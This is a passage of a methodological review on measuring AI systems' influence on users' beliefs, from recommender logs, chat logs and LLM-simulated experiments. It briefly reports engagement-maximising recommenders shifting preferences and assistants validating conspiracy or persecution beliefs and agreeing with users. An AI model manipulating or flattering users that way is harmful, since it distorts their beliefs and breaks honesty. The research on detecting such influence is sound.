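Both studies measured behaviour rather than belief. People can share an article without believing it, and they buy things for many reasons. But the platform logs behaviour in the same way for everyone, exposed or not, so neither study had to deal with missing outcomes.

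### A user model trained on recommender logs

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to estimate something closer to belief, namely how users' preferences would have developed under a different recommender. The alternatives included a random recommender, which served as a rough stand-in for having none.

Their data are histories of the lists a recommender showed and the item each user chose. A neural network takes a history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's current preferences. A fixed formula, the choice model, then uses those preferences to give the probability of choosing each item, which is proportional to the item's frequency in the list times an exponential function of how well it fits the preferences. Nobody observes the preferences, so the network learns by predicting the choices.

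To answer a counterfactual question about one user, the method works in three stages:

- One network uses the user's recorded choices to estimate the preferences she had at the start.
- The analyst replaces the old recommender with the new one.
- Another network, given the estimated starting preferences, simulates her choices one at a time, adding each to the history before predicting the next.

These are the three steps Hammond and colleagues describe for computing a counterfactual from a full causal model, with learned networks in place of known equations.

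The method requires a roughly correct choice model. Carroll and colleagues argue that inferring preferences would be too difficult without one. Even then, different distributions over preferences can imply exactly the same choices, and no amount of choice data can distinguish them. The logs must also come from varied recommenders, because the network has to predict responses to sequences of lists that are not in its training data.

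Real users' preferences can't be observed, so the test used simulated users, whose preferences were represented as points on a circle and drifted by a known rule. The researchers trained the networks on 7,500 histories of ten choices each. The main network predicted users' next preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rule. It also approximately reproduced how a population's preferences would drift under the random recommender. Counterfactual predictions for individual users were somewhat worse, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to the uncertain starting preferences and the change of recommender.

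The learned model was least accurate about the recommender that an auditor would most want to catch. The researchers trained this recommender purely to maximise long-term engagement, and it pushed users' preferences far from where they began. They scored recommenders by how well the chosen items suited users' current preferences, their initial ones and the ones they would have developed under random recommendations. The learned model estimated the engagement-maximising recommender's total score at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. For a recommender trained to avoid such shifts, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. The model still ranked the two correctly, so a designer could have used it to identify the worse one, but it understated the harm from maximising engagement.

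The test was also easier than a real deployment because the training data had no confounding to remove. The simulated recommender chose its lists without regard to the user's preferences, and half the histories came from lists picked uniformly at random from a fixed set. A commercial recommender chooses lists to suit each user, which can confound estimates of its influence. The analyst can adjust for this if the logs contain everything the recommender used, but the advertising study shows how often platforms fail to keep such records.

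### Logs of conversations with assistants

Unlike friends' links and advertisements, conversations with an assistant begin with the user, and the wording of her question often reveals what she hopes to hear. An assistant that tends to agree with its users will then give enthusiasts a favourable answer and sceptics an unfavourable one, so prior opinion confounds the effect of the answer.

Chat logs are better than advertising records in one respect. An assistant's answer depends on the text it receives, including any stored memories and hidden instructions, and on chance in the choice of words. If the log contains all of that text, two users with identical text would get different answers only by chance, whatever they privately believed. But beyond the first short question, hardly any two conversations are identical, so the analyst must decide which ones are similar enough to compare. The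 argument also covers only which answer a user received. It does not help estimate the effect of consulting the assistant at all, since the user decided whether to do so.

The larger gap is in data on the outcome, the change in belief, because few users state a belief before they ask and fewer return to state it afterwards. Later messages are a poor substitute because users convinced by the answer may leave, so the messages over-represent those who doubt it and stay to argue.

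*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent analysis, used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. One rating was for "reality distortion potential", meaning that the conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. The study measures how often assistants do things that seem likely to mislead, such as confirming a user's account of being persecuted, but it cannot establish how many users would have held the same belief anyway. Many people who tell an assistant they are being persecuted presumably believed it beforehand.

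Sharma and colleagues found some users who had acted on conspiracy theories that the assistant had validated, and others who regretted sending messages it had drafted. A user who writes "I should have listened to my own intuition" is estimating what she would have done without the assistant, which is better evidence than a rating of the transcript but still only her opinion. They also found that, among conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They decline to attribute this increase to any version of the model, because the kinds of people who leave feedback and users' trust in AI may also have changed.

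Researchers can get closer to a causal effect by using an event that users did not choose. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used the release dates of new versions of OpenAI's GPT models to study WildChat, a public collection of conversations with those models. They found that the diversity of concepts in users' own messages dropped suddenly and lastingly after some releases. This fits their hypothesis that models learn people's views and feed them back, entrenching them. They also found increases in some cases, and suggest that these may come from people making better use of a versatile tool.

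Individual users don't choose a model's release date, which avoids one kind of selection, but a new version may attract different users or prompt users to try different tasks. Diversity of concepts is also an indirect measure of belief. People who use an assistant for more programming and less conversation would mention fewer concepts without having changed their minds. The study is therefore stronger evidence that usage changed when the models did than that beliefs converged.

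Results also depend on whose conversations a log contains. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed users over time in WildChat and in logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The two groups differed enough that the paper warns against generalising from WildChat to the average user. Its other main finding is that individuals' habits persist. If people keep using assistants in the same way, a user's earlier conversations may be as informative about her as past sharing was on Facebook, though they would help least with subjects she had never raised.

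Experiments that record beliefs have the opposite strengths, because researchers recruit the participants and decide what the assistant will do. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for it or against it. Because all participants started out unsure, the study avoided comparing believers with sceptics, who differ in many other ways. The design can establish the difference between the effects of the two kinds of argument. It provides weaker evidence about the effect of either one compared with no conversation, because the study had no such control group and relied on earlier work in which beliefs barely changed after an unrelated chat.

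*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) had a control condition and found that personalised replies moved people's ratings of true and false statements towards accuracy. That comparison supports an average effect for the replies it tested. By contrast, *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that people's ratings before and after a conversation differed by an average of 0.94 or 1.30 points on a ten-point scale, depending on the set of questions. These averages ignore the direction of change, so they would be above zero even if people had only used the scale inconsistently.

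None of these trials can serve as a benchmark for estimates from logs the way the Facebook experiments did. Their participants talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to, while the people in the logs came with their own questions. A within-study comparison for assistants would require a randomised experiment among ordinary users, with belief measured the same way for users inside and outside it. Until someone runs one, the errors in the advertising study are a reasonable warning about estimates from chat logs, because analysts of those logs have thousands fewer features of each user and usually no record of the outcome.

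## How well simulated experiments reproduce the effects found in real ones

Experiments with real people take time and money, so many researchers now simulate them with language models in place of participants. The researcher can assign messages at random and record every simulated participant's belief, whereas chat logs usually lack both random assignment and recorded beliefs. A simulation is only worth running if its effects resemble the real ones, and researchers have now compared the two for hundreds of experiments.

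### Simulated participants and direct forecasts

A simulated participant is a language model prompted to answer as a described person would. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, for example, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a 29-year-old woman with some college education who has never married, lives in a household of six and is somewhat liberal. They then give the model a short passage she has supposedly read and a question to answer on a scale from 1 to 6.

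To estimate a message's effect, a researcher simulates many participants from different descriptions, shows each one version of the message, and subtracts one version's average rating from the other's. Suppose 500 simulated adults read the assistant's real answer about the supplement and rate "it works" at 62 on average, while another 500 read a neutral answer and average 50. The simulated effect is 12 points. The researcher could even give both answers to the same described person, which Holland's fundamental problem rules out for real people. But the model generates both ratings, and changing the message may also somewhat change the person it simulates.

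Researchers can also describe the whole experiment to the model and ask how large the effect will be. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Can large language models help predict results*, using a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Success with one method need not carry over to the other, because a model that forecasts an effect directly can draw on what it has read about how small such effects usually are, while a simulated participant only answers the question it is given.

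### Seventy survey experiments

The most thorough test of simulated participants appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. The experiments had 119,330 participants in total and measured 469 effects. The researchers gave GPT-4 the messages and questions along with profiles of invented participants. The profiles covered age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* in the German newspaper taz.

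The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects. Some of these experiments could have appeared in GPT-4's training data. But the correlation was also high (0.90 in the earlier version) for experiments that had not been published or posted by its training cutoff, so GPT-4 was not just reproducing results from its training data. Several open-weight models also did well.

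The study also found that the simulated effects were about twice as large as the real ones, though taz notes that human forecasters overestimate effects too. In a commentary, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, adds that combined forecasts from people and the model were more accurate than either alone. He also mentions some differences in accuracy between groups, with higher accuracy for white and Republican samples.

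The other weakness appeared in 15 "megastudies", each of which tests many interventions at once. Across their 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. This is probably partly because the interventions in a megastudy often aim at the same outcome and have similar effects, so small errors can change their ranking. Effects from 70 experiments on different subjects vary widely and are easier to rank. A developer comparing ten possible answers about one supplement has a problem more like a megastudy.

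*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 published psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. It used a looser measure of success, whether a simulation reproduced the original finding. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. The simulated effects were consistently larger than the originals.

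These replication rates are hard to interpret because most published experiments report an effect, so a model that always produced the effect the researchers were looking for would score very well. Its mistakes would show up in experiments with null results. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) notes that language models often give significant results where the original studies had null findings. This is a serious fault for a verifier, because such a simulation would show influence in harmless messages.

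### Training on past experiments

Kolluri and colleagues tried to improve simulations by training models on the results of real experiments. Their dataset contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments. They trained two fairly small open models on 170 of these experiments and tested them on the other 40.

The score was the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers within each condition, where lower is better. Before training, the better of the two models scored 0.205, no better than spreading answers evenly over the scale (0.203). Training reduced its score by 26%, to 0.151, on experiments it had never seen. GPT-4o scored 0.174, and resampling the real participants gave 0.125, a rough estimate of the best possible score. Training therefore took the model about two thirds of the way from evenly spread answers to that estimate.

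In another test, Kolluri and colleagues trained the smaller of the two models on three quarters of the conditions and had it predict the rest. The distance between its predictions and the real answers fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063, which was smaller than the distance for a resample of the participants. This looks like evidence that the model had learned the effects of messages, and they suggest that language models may already capture such effects but predict the baseline answers poorly.

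The score measures how closely simulated answers match real ones within each condition, so it does not show whether the model reproduces the differences between conditions. Suppose that 25 messages each raise an average rating of 50 by between 0 and 3 points. A model could learn the usual distribution of answers from some of the messages, ignore the text of a new one, and still match its distribution closely. It would estimate the new message's effect as roughly zero. To detect this, the researchers would have to calculate the differences between the simulated averages for each condition and compare them with the real differences.

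The results show that the choice of measure matters even for responses. The training that most improved the models' predicted distributions of responses made them less accurate about individuals in unseen experiments. A model can do well on individual accuracy by predicting an answer near the middle of the scale for everyone. In 30% of the test experiments, always predicting the midpoint was more accurate than drawing answers at random from the true distribution.

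### Accuracy on responses and on effects, measured together

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated answers. They used a climate change experiment that randomly assigned 59,508 participants in 62 countries to a control group or to one of 11 interventions, such as reading that 99% of climate scientists agree about global warming, or writing a letter for a child to open in 25 years. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured by the number of trees (0 to 8) each participant planted by doing a web task.

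Li and Ji compared three language models, which simulated each participant from a profile, with two simple regressions that predicted answers from people's traits. The response error is the average gap between a person's real and predicted answers. The effect error is the average gap between an intervention's real and predicted effects in a country. Both are in points out of 100.

| | Regressions | Language models |
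|---|---|---|
| Response error, all outcomes | 23.0 to 23.7 | 24.3 to 26.1 |
| Effect error, all outcomes | 4.3 to 4.4 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Effect error, belief | 3.0 | 6.5 to 12.5 |
| Effect error, policy support | 2.9 | 3.3 to 6.5 |
| Effect error, action | 7.0 to 7.2 | 8.4 to 16.4 |

On average, the language models' response error was 1.07 times that of the regressions, but their effect error was 2.10 times as large. The two kinds of model look nearly equal if compared only on response error.

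The two errors can come apart because an effect is a difference between two averages:

error in the effect = error in the average with the message − error in the average without it.

Suppose the real averages are 60 with a message and 57 without it. One model predicts 70 and 67. It is 10 points too high both times, so the errors cancel and it gets the effect of 3 points right. Another model predicts 63 and 54. Its averages are off by only 3 points, but in opposite directions, so it predicts an effect of 9 points.

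Li and Ji also imitated a researcher who chooses a prompt before knowing any effects. They tried several prompts on the control group, and the one with the lowest response error included the real answers of six similar people from the same country and condition. When they used this prompt for the whole experiment, the effect error increased in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome, even though the prompt gave the models some human answers from the intervention groups. For action, Claude 3 Haiku's effect error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which had the model reason from a person's values to beliefs to norms, reduced the effect error in 8 of 9 combinations but did not consistently do better on response error.

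Two further experiments partly support this. For one from 12 countries, on protecting people against climate disinformation, Li and Ji compared three prompts. The reasoning prompt had the highest response error (29.7) but by far the lowest effect error (4.3). The prompt with examples had a response error of 21.1 and an effect error of 19.3, both lower than the plain prompt's. So choosing a prompt by its response error does not always make effects less accurate, but here it would have missed the prompt with the lowest effect error. In the other experiment, from 27 countries, the reasoning prompt again had the highest response error and the lowest effect error, although the differences were small.

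Across the 62 countries in the main experiment, the two errors correlated at only 0.10. This is weaker evidence than the result about prompts, because splitting about 960 participants per country across 12 conditions leaves only about 80 people in each group. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, sampling error alone would make a perfect prediction of an effect look wrong by about 2.5 points on average. Noise of this size would hide much of any real relationship between the errors. The regressions' errors of about 3 points for belief and policy support may also be mostly noise, in which case the language models did even worse relative to the regressions than the factor of 2.10 suggests.

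However, the regressions had an advantage because they learned from human answers in every condition. Li and Ji describe the fitting in two ways. If they fitted a separate regression to each condition, it could learn that condition's average. If they pooled the conditions and used only people's traits, the regression would have predicted almost no effect for any intervention, and it still beat the language models. In either case, the comparison shows that a model can have a low response error and a large effect error, but not that regressions could predict the effect of a message nobody had tried.

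The study's three experiments are also limited to climate change. Li and Ji used three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now well behind the best available, and did not train them on human data.

### Attitudes tied too closely to behaviour

People often fail to act on their beliefs. In the human data, the correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated data, it was 0.39 with the plain prompt, 0.49 with the examples and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. In a simulation like this, a user who becomes convinced that a supplement works would also tend to buy it.

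Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, found the same problem with false claims, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. In three surveys, the correlation between believing such claims and being willing to share them was 0.34 to 0.61 for real participants and 0.74 to 0.96 for simulated participants with the same profiles. The profiles also explained 58% to 87% of the variation in simulated answers, compared with 4% to 23% in real ones, so the simulated participants followed their descriptions too closely. Information about whom a person talks to helped predict the real answers, but the simulated participants made almost no use of it.

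Li and Ji suggest that the models partly infer behaviour from attitudes instead of predicting the intervention's effect on behaviour. To check this, they rewrote three interventions to remove or reverse their arguments. Reversing an argument generally reduced the models' overestimates of its effect on attitudes. For the scientific consensus message, the overestimate for belief fell by 4.5 points. Estimates for action did not move in a consistent direction.

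The tight link between belief and behaviour cannot fully explain the errors in the estimated effects, because the reasoning prompt tied the two most closely and still gave the best effect estimates overall. When Li and Ji told the model to infer attitudes and behaviour separately, its estimates for behaviour became worse for all three interventions. Telling it that behaviour changes less than attitudes do improved the estimate for one intervention, hardly changed it for another and made it 8 points worse for the third. Li and Ji conclude that the models do not seem to capture how a particular intervention changes what people do.

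### How a strong correlation can hide a large error

Much of the apparent disagreement between the *Nature* study and Li and Ji's study comes from differences in what they measured. Suppose four messages actually raise belief by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a simulation predicts 3, 6, 9 and 12.

| | Message A | Message B | Message C | Message D | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
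| Simulated effect | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 5 |
| Assuming no effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The correlation between the real and simulated effects is 1, because each simulated effect is three times the real one, which preserves their order and relative spacing. Yet the simulated effects are off by 5 points on average, twice the error from assuming that no message has any effect. If a safety specification allowed a message to move belief by at most 5 points, three of the four messages would wrongly fail if judged by the simulation.

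A correlation between simulated and real effects is enough for someone who only needs to pick the strongest message, including someone with bad intentions. According to Bickley, the *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A model may refuse to write such a post but still be able to choose the most harmful one from a list. Someone verifying a limit on influence also needs the size of the effect, which simulations get wrong more often.

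The right divisor for correcting predictions varies in practice, although three works for every prediction in the table. In Li and Ji's experiment, Claude 3 Haiku had the largest effect error of the three models for belief and the smallest for action, so a single correction for all outcomes would not have worked. A researcher with human results from similar messages can estimate a correction, but how well it transports to new messages is again uncertain.

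Because simulated effect sizes are inflated, some researchers propose using simulations only to rank interventions. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, warn that such rankings are coarser than they look. For example, if a simulation estimates effects of 9 and 12 points for two interventions, researchers may not be able to tell which is really stronger. They can only find out how coarse the rankings are in a given domain by comparing them with human data. Li and Ji similarly conclude that researchers should use simulations to screen candidate messages, then test the best ones on people.

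### Inflated and shrunken effects

Simulations more often err by inflating effects. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models overestimated effects by a factor of 2 to 10 and got the direction of significant effects wrong 10% to 32% of the time. Inflation also occurs in simulated conversations, which are closer to what an AI assistant does. In *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) ran 1,080 persuasion dialogues between simulated people with different personalities, who changed their beliefs more than people do in comparable human data.

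Simulated effects may be too large for several reasons. Real participants skim messages, forget them or distrust the researcher, whereas a model processes every word of the prompt and may treat a message as a cue that its answer should change. Simulated people also vary too little, which inflates any effect stated in standard deviations. In Kolluri and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's answers had a standard deviation of 0.154, compared with 0.192 for people, so even a correct difference in averages would look 25% too large. That is much less than a doubling, and it would not affect Li and Ji's errors, which are measured in points.

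Other simulated effects are too small. One intervention in the climate experiment asked people to imagine themselves in 2030 and write a letter to their present selves, and the model underestimated its effect on action. Li and Ji found that the model's estimates were more accurate for messages about social norms, and suggest that models do worse when an effect depends on personal experience that is not in the text. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, made a similar error. Having more turns left affected people's choices but not the choices Centaur generated itself.

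A verifier cannot treat a simulated effect as an upper limit on the real one, so a small simulated effect does not rule out a large real effect. An assistant's answer may affect a user partly through factors outside the text, such as her exhaustion or her past experience with the assistant, and a simulation could miss that influence.

### Whether newer models do better

The best evidence on recent models comes from their direct forecasts of effects. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first became public in 2026. Vivalt tested each model only on results released after its training data ended and gave it no internet access.

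The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Part of this error is sampling noise in the trials. Where the data allowed that noise to be removed, Astra's mean squared error was 0.0145, compared with 0.0383 for always predicting zero. The square roots of these two figures give a typical error of about 0.12 standard deviations for Astra and a typical effect of about 0.20.

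These forecasts were also nearly the right size. Regressing the results on the forecasts gave a slope of 0.86 for Astra and between 0.86 and 0.90 for two recent Anthropic models. The slope would have been 0.5 if the forecasts had been exactly twice the real effects, and GPT-4's simulated effects were roughly that large. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges did so 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. A verifier could use such ranges to decide which messages most need a human trial.

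It is unclear how much of this improvement is due to newer models. On the same 21 papers, GPT-5.1 had a mean squared error of 0.030 and the five later models all fell between 0.021 and 0.024, which suggests some progress followed by small gains. But Vivalt's study also differs from the earlier ones in method and subject, and it did not simulate any participants. A new model that forecasts effect sizes well when given a whole study plan might still exaggerate them when it simulates one participant at a time.

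The plans may also have made the task easier because they state exactly what the researchers will do and measure. A few also include pilot results, though leaving out those papers made little difference. Forecasts tended to be more accurate for studies with longer descriptions. A verifier with a chat transcript has the full message but often knows little about the user, and would have to specify the baseline, the population and the measure of belief before a model could forecast an effect.

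## How a simulated person can change when the message changes

Random assignment works in a trial with people because their traits are set before they read anything. A simulated participant starts with only the traits in its description, perhaps an age and a sex, and the language model fills in the rest from everything in its prompt, including the message. Two simulated participants with identical descriptions can therefore end up with different traits if they read different messages, and random assignment doesn't prevent this.

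Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot's role-play to a game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot normally just gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, without choosing an object. If the other player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, when a model plays a person, many characters fit the text so far, and each new piece of text narrows them down rather than revealing one chosen in advance.

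### An average over the wrong people

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, a study from Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, work out what this does to an estimated effect. In a real trial, the average belief after a message is

the sum over all traits of (average belief of people with those traits after the message) × P(traits | persona),

where the persona is the stated description. In a simulation it is

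the sum over all traits of (average belief of people with those traits after the message) × P(traits | persona, message).

The first factor, how each kind of person responds, is the same in both. Even if the model predicts it perfectly, the estimated effect can be wrong because the message has also changed the second factor, who is responding.

Suppose that half of 30-year-olds are athletes, and that 80% of athletes and 40% of others believe the supplement works, whatever they read. A researcher compares a technical answer about the supplement with a plain one. The model simulates an athlete 70% of the time when given the technical answer and 30% of the time when given the plain one.

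| | Technical answer | Plain answer | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes among real readers | 50% | 50% | |
| Belief among real readers | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Athletes among simulated readers | 70% | 30% | |
| Belief among simulated readers | 68% | 52% | 16 points |

The 68% is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%, and the 52% is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40%. Simulating more people would only give a more precise estimate of the false 16-point effect.

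The same shift can hide a real effect. If the plain answer raised belief by 16 points in both groups, 96% of athletes and 56% of others would believe after reading it. With athletes making up 30% of the simulated readers, the average would be 68%, the same as for the technical answer, and a verifier would conclude that the two answers were equally persuasive. Lin and colleagues show that the simulated effect always equals the true effect plus a positive or negative term for the change in the simulated people.

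Models treat a message as evidence about its reader because they learn mostly from observational data. People who read technical discussions of supplements often train seriously, so a model predicting who reads a technical text can reasonably infer an athlete. The same inference is a mistake in an experiment, where the text is assigned at random. Pearl's hierarchy distinguishes these two cases as seeing and doing.

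*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a related error in which a model treats its own choices as evidence. An expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the chosen box always contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention, which carries no information about where the prize is. A simulated experiment would have to treat the message as an intervention too.

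Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, point out that a simulated experiment recovers the effect on the model's output. They conclude that the design of a test on people makes its result correct, but that a simulated result can only be assumed to hold for people.

### A price that changes the rest of the shop

The model also fills in details of the situation that the prompt leaves out. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) had GPT-4o mini play a customer looking at one of 40 supermarket products, at 11 prices from zero to twice the regular price. They asked it to fill in details that should stay the same when an experimenter changes one price. As the price rose, the model gave higher values for the price the customer last paid, the price of a competing brand and the number of days until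 the product expired. These associations are plausible in real shops, since a shop that charges more for one brand probably charges more for others.

Gui and Toubia also gave the purchase question to a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, with prices drawn at random. People bought less as prices rose, while the simulated customers bought more at first and then less, even with the zero price excluded. The simulation therefore got the direction of the effect wrong over part of the price range. This is what one would expect if a low price made everything else in the shop seem cheap too, but it does not prove that the invented details caused the error, because the model may also misjudge how a given customer responds to a price.

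An assistant's answer could have similar side effects. If the assistant advises the user to see a doctor before taking the supplement, the model might infer that she has mentioned an illness and simulate a more worried person.

### Asking about traits the message cannot change

To detect such shifts, Lin and colleagues use traits that the message cannot affect as negative control outcomes, like the earlier earnings in the job-training data. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guide for epidemiologists, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) point out that a valid control must also share its sources of bias with the outcome of interest. In a simulation, the control must therefore depend on the unstated traits that also affect belief.

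After each message, the researcher asks simulated participants about the control, then compares the answers using the total variation distance. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often each answer occurs. It is 0 if the two distributions match and 1 if they have no answers in common. For athletes in the supplement example, the distance is ½ × (|0.7 − 0.3| + |0.3 − 0.7|) = 0.4.

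Lin and colleagues tested six models: two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, the much smaller Gemma-3-4B, and Gemini 3 Flash. The descriptions gave only age and sex. In one task, simulated participants read a statement in favour of either stricter border enforcement or immigration reform, then rated the priority of reducing illegal immigration. In the other two tasks, they asked an assistant for a book or a film. The assistant had instructions to discuss a particular title with a positive or negative bias, and after several turns the simulated participants rated how likely they were to read or watch it. The controls included race, citizenship, party and political ideology. Each question went to a separate copy of the conversation, so no answer could influence another.

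Before any correction, the distances were substantial across models and tasks. In the survey, they were similar for most models but much higher for Gemma-3-4B. In the conversations, they varied widely. Lin and colleagues show the distances only in graphs. Part of each distance is due to chance, because most models had only 30 runs per message for each described person. If a person were equally likely to answer yes or no to a question under both messages, the average distance would still be about 0.10. With the five runs used for Gemini, it would be about 0.25.

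Some of the controls are also questionable, such as the priority of dealing with terrorism, which a real person might rate higher after reading a statement about national security. A change in race or citizenship is much better evidence that the model has simulated somebody else.

More capable models may be more prone to the problem because they are better at inferring a reader from a text. In the film task, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B showed very little change in the controls, and they were also the worst at repeating their stated traits after a conversation about books. But Gemma-3-4B had the largest distance in the survey, so the pattern is not consistent.

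### Stating more traits

If a missing trait is causing the problem, the researcher can try adding it to the description. In the supplement example, describing half of the participants as athletes under both messages would bring belief to 60% in each group. Lin and colleagues automate this. They ask simulated participants in both conditions about another trait, pick one of the answers at random, add it to the description for both conditions and run the experiment again.

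This makes the groups more alike, but their makeup may still differ from that of the real population. If the technical answer produced 90% athletes and the plain one 30%, the procedure would make about 60% of participants athletes in both groups, when the real share is 50%. The false effect would disappear, but if the real effect differed between athletes and others, the average would give athletes too much weight.

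The results depended on which traits the researchers added. In the survey, the distances eventually fell, but for several models they first rose as the researchers added region, income, education and marital status. Adding religion lowered the distances in many models, and adding questions about the subject itself, such as whether the person had lived abroad, lowered them further. In the conversations, the procedure clearly helped Gemma-4-31B with both books and films, while GPT-OSS-20B hardly improved. The estimated effects changed in the early rounds and then settled, which suggests that changes in the simulated people had contributed to the original estimates. Some of the fall in the distances may have occurred because more detailed descriptions made answers less variable, which would reduce the part of the distance due to chance.

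Gui and Toubia object that putting a trait in the prompt makes it artificially salient. Statistically adjusting for a trait after an experiment doesn't change what people did, but adding it to a prompt changes the decision being simulated. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a rival to Coca-Cola at $8.26 in the prompt, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than that and refused it otherwise, although real shoppers often don't notice the rival's price.

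A second test measured the average gap between real and simulated purchase rates as traits were added to the simulated person's description in stages. With 14 demographic traits, the gap was 0.225. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money reduced it to 0.097, but with 25 traits it was back up to 0.203.

These findings are compatible because Lin and colleagues measured whether the simulated groups resembled each other, while Gui and Toubia measured whether simulated customers behaved like real ones. Adding a trait can make the groups more alike and the customers less realistic. Both studies also support using a few relevant traits rather than a long list, since the largest improvement in purchase rates came from one trait closely related to spending. However, Gui and Toubia added the traits in a fixed order, so the later loss of accuracy may be due to particular traits rather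 than their number. A larger error in purchase rates also does not necessarily mean a larger error in the effect of price.

Adding traits can cause another problem in studies of persuasion. Some of the traits Lin and colleagues added were opinions close to the outcome, such as whether the country's borders are secure. A model that sticks to a stated opinion may be harder to persuade than a person who holds it. The estimated effect would then settle at too low a value, and its stability would look like success. Lin and colleagues did not run the experiments on people, so their results can't rule this out.

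It is also hard to make a model simulate someone who has no preference. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a simulated person from risk-seeking to cautious and checked whether unrelated choices changed, such as the colour of a phone case. When the description stated a definite preference about the unrelated choice, at most 3.6% of 477 test cases shifted by more than 0.15 in total variation distance. When it said the person had no preference, between 38% and 76% of cases shifted by more than that, depending on the model. Instructions to keep unrelated preferences fixed did not reliably help.

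Ren and colleagues reduced the shifts by 72% to 88% by preventing the model from reading the risk trait while it compared the options, but this also removed nearly all of the intended effect on risky choices. They changed a trait rather than a message, but a similar trade-off seems likely with messages, since the model has to read a message to simulate its influence. An enthusiast or a sceptic may therefore be easier to hold constant than an undecided user, who is often the focus of a persuasion study.

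### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia prefer a different remedy, which is to state in the prompt that the price was drawn at random and from what range. They argue that a prompt such as "the product is priced at $5; do you buy it?" is ambiguous. It could mean what customers do when a shop happens to charge $5, or what they would do if an experimenter set the price at $5. The correct answers differ, so no model, however good, can answer both questions correctly from the same words.

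Revealing the design reduced the error in purchase rates for every GPT model tested, by between 1% and over 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still large. Training the model on survey answers about other kinds of product helped much more. The error was then 0.134 when neither the training nor the test prompts revealed the design, and 0.113 when both did. When the training data also included irrelevant records of Amazon purchases, revealing the design in both sets of prompts made a bigger difference, reducing the error from 0.233 to 0.120.

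The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting what a customer would do. Some of the improvement may come from this change of role, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the other change.

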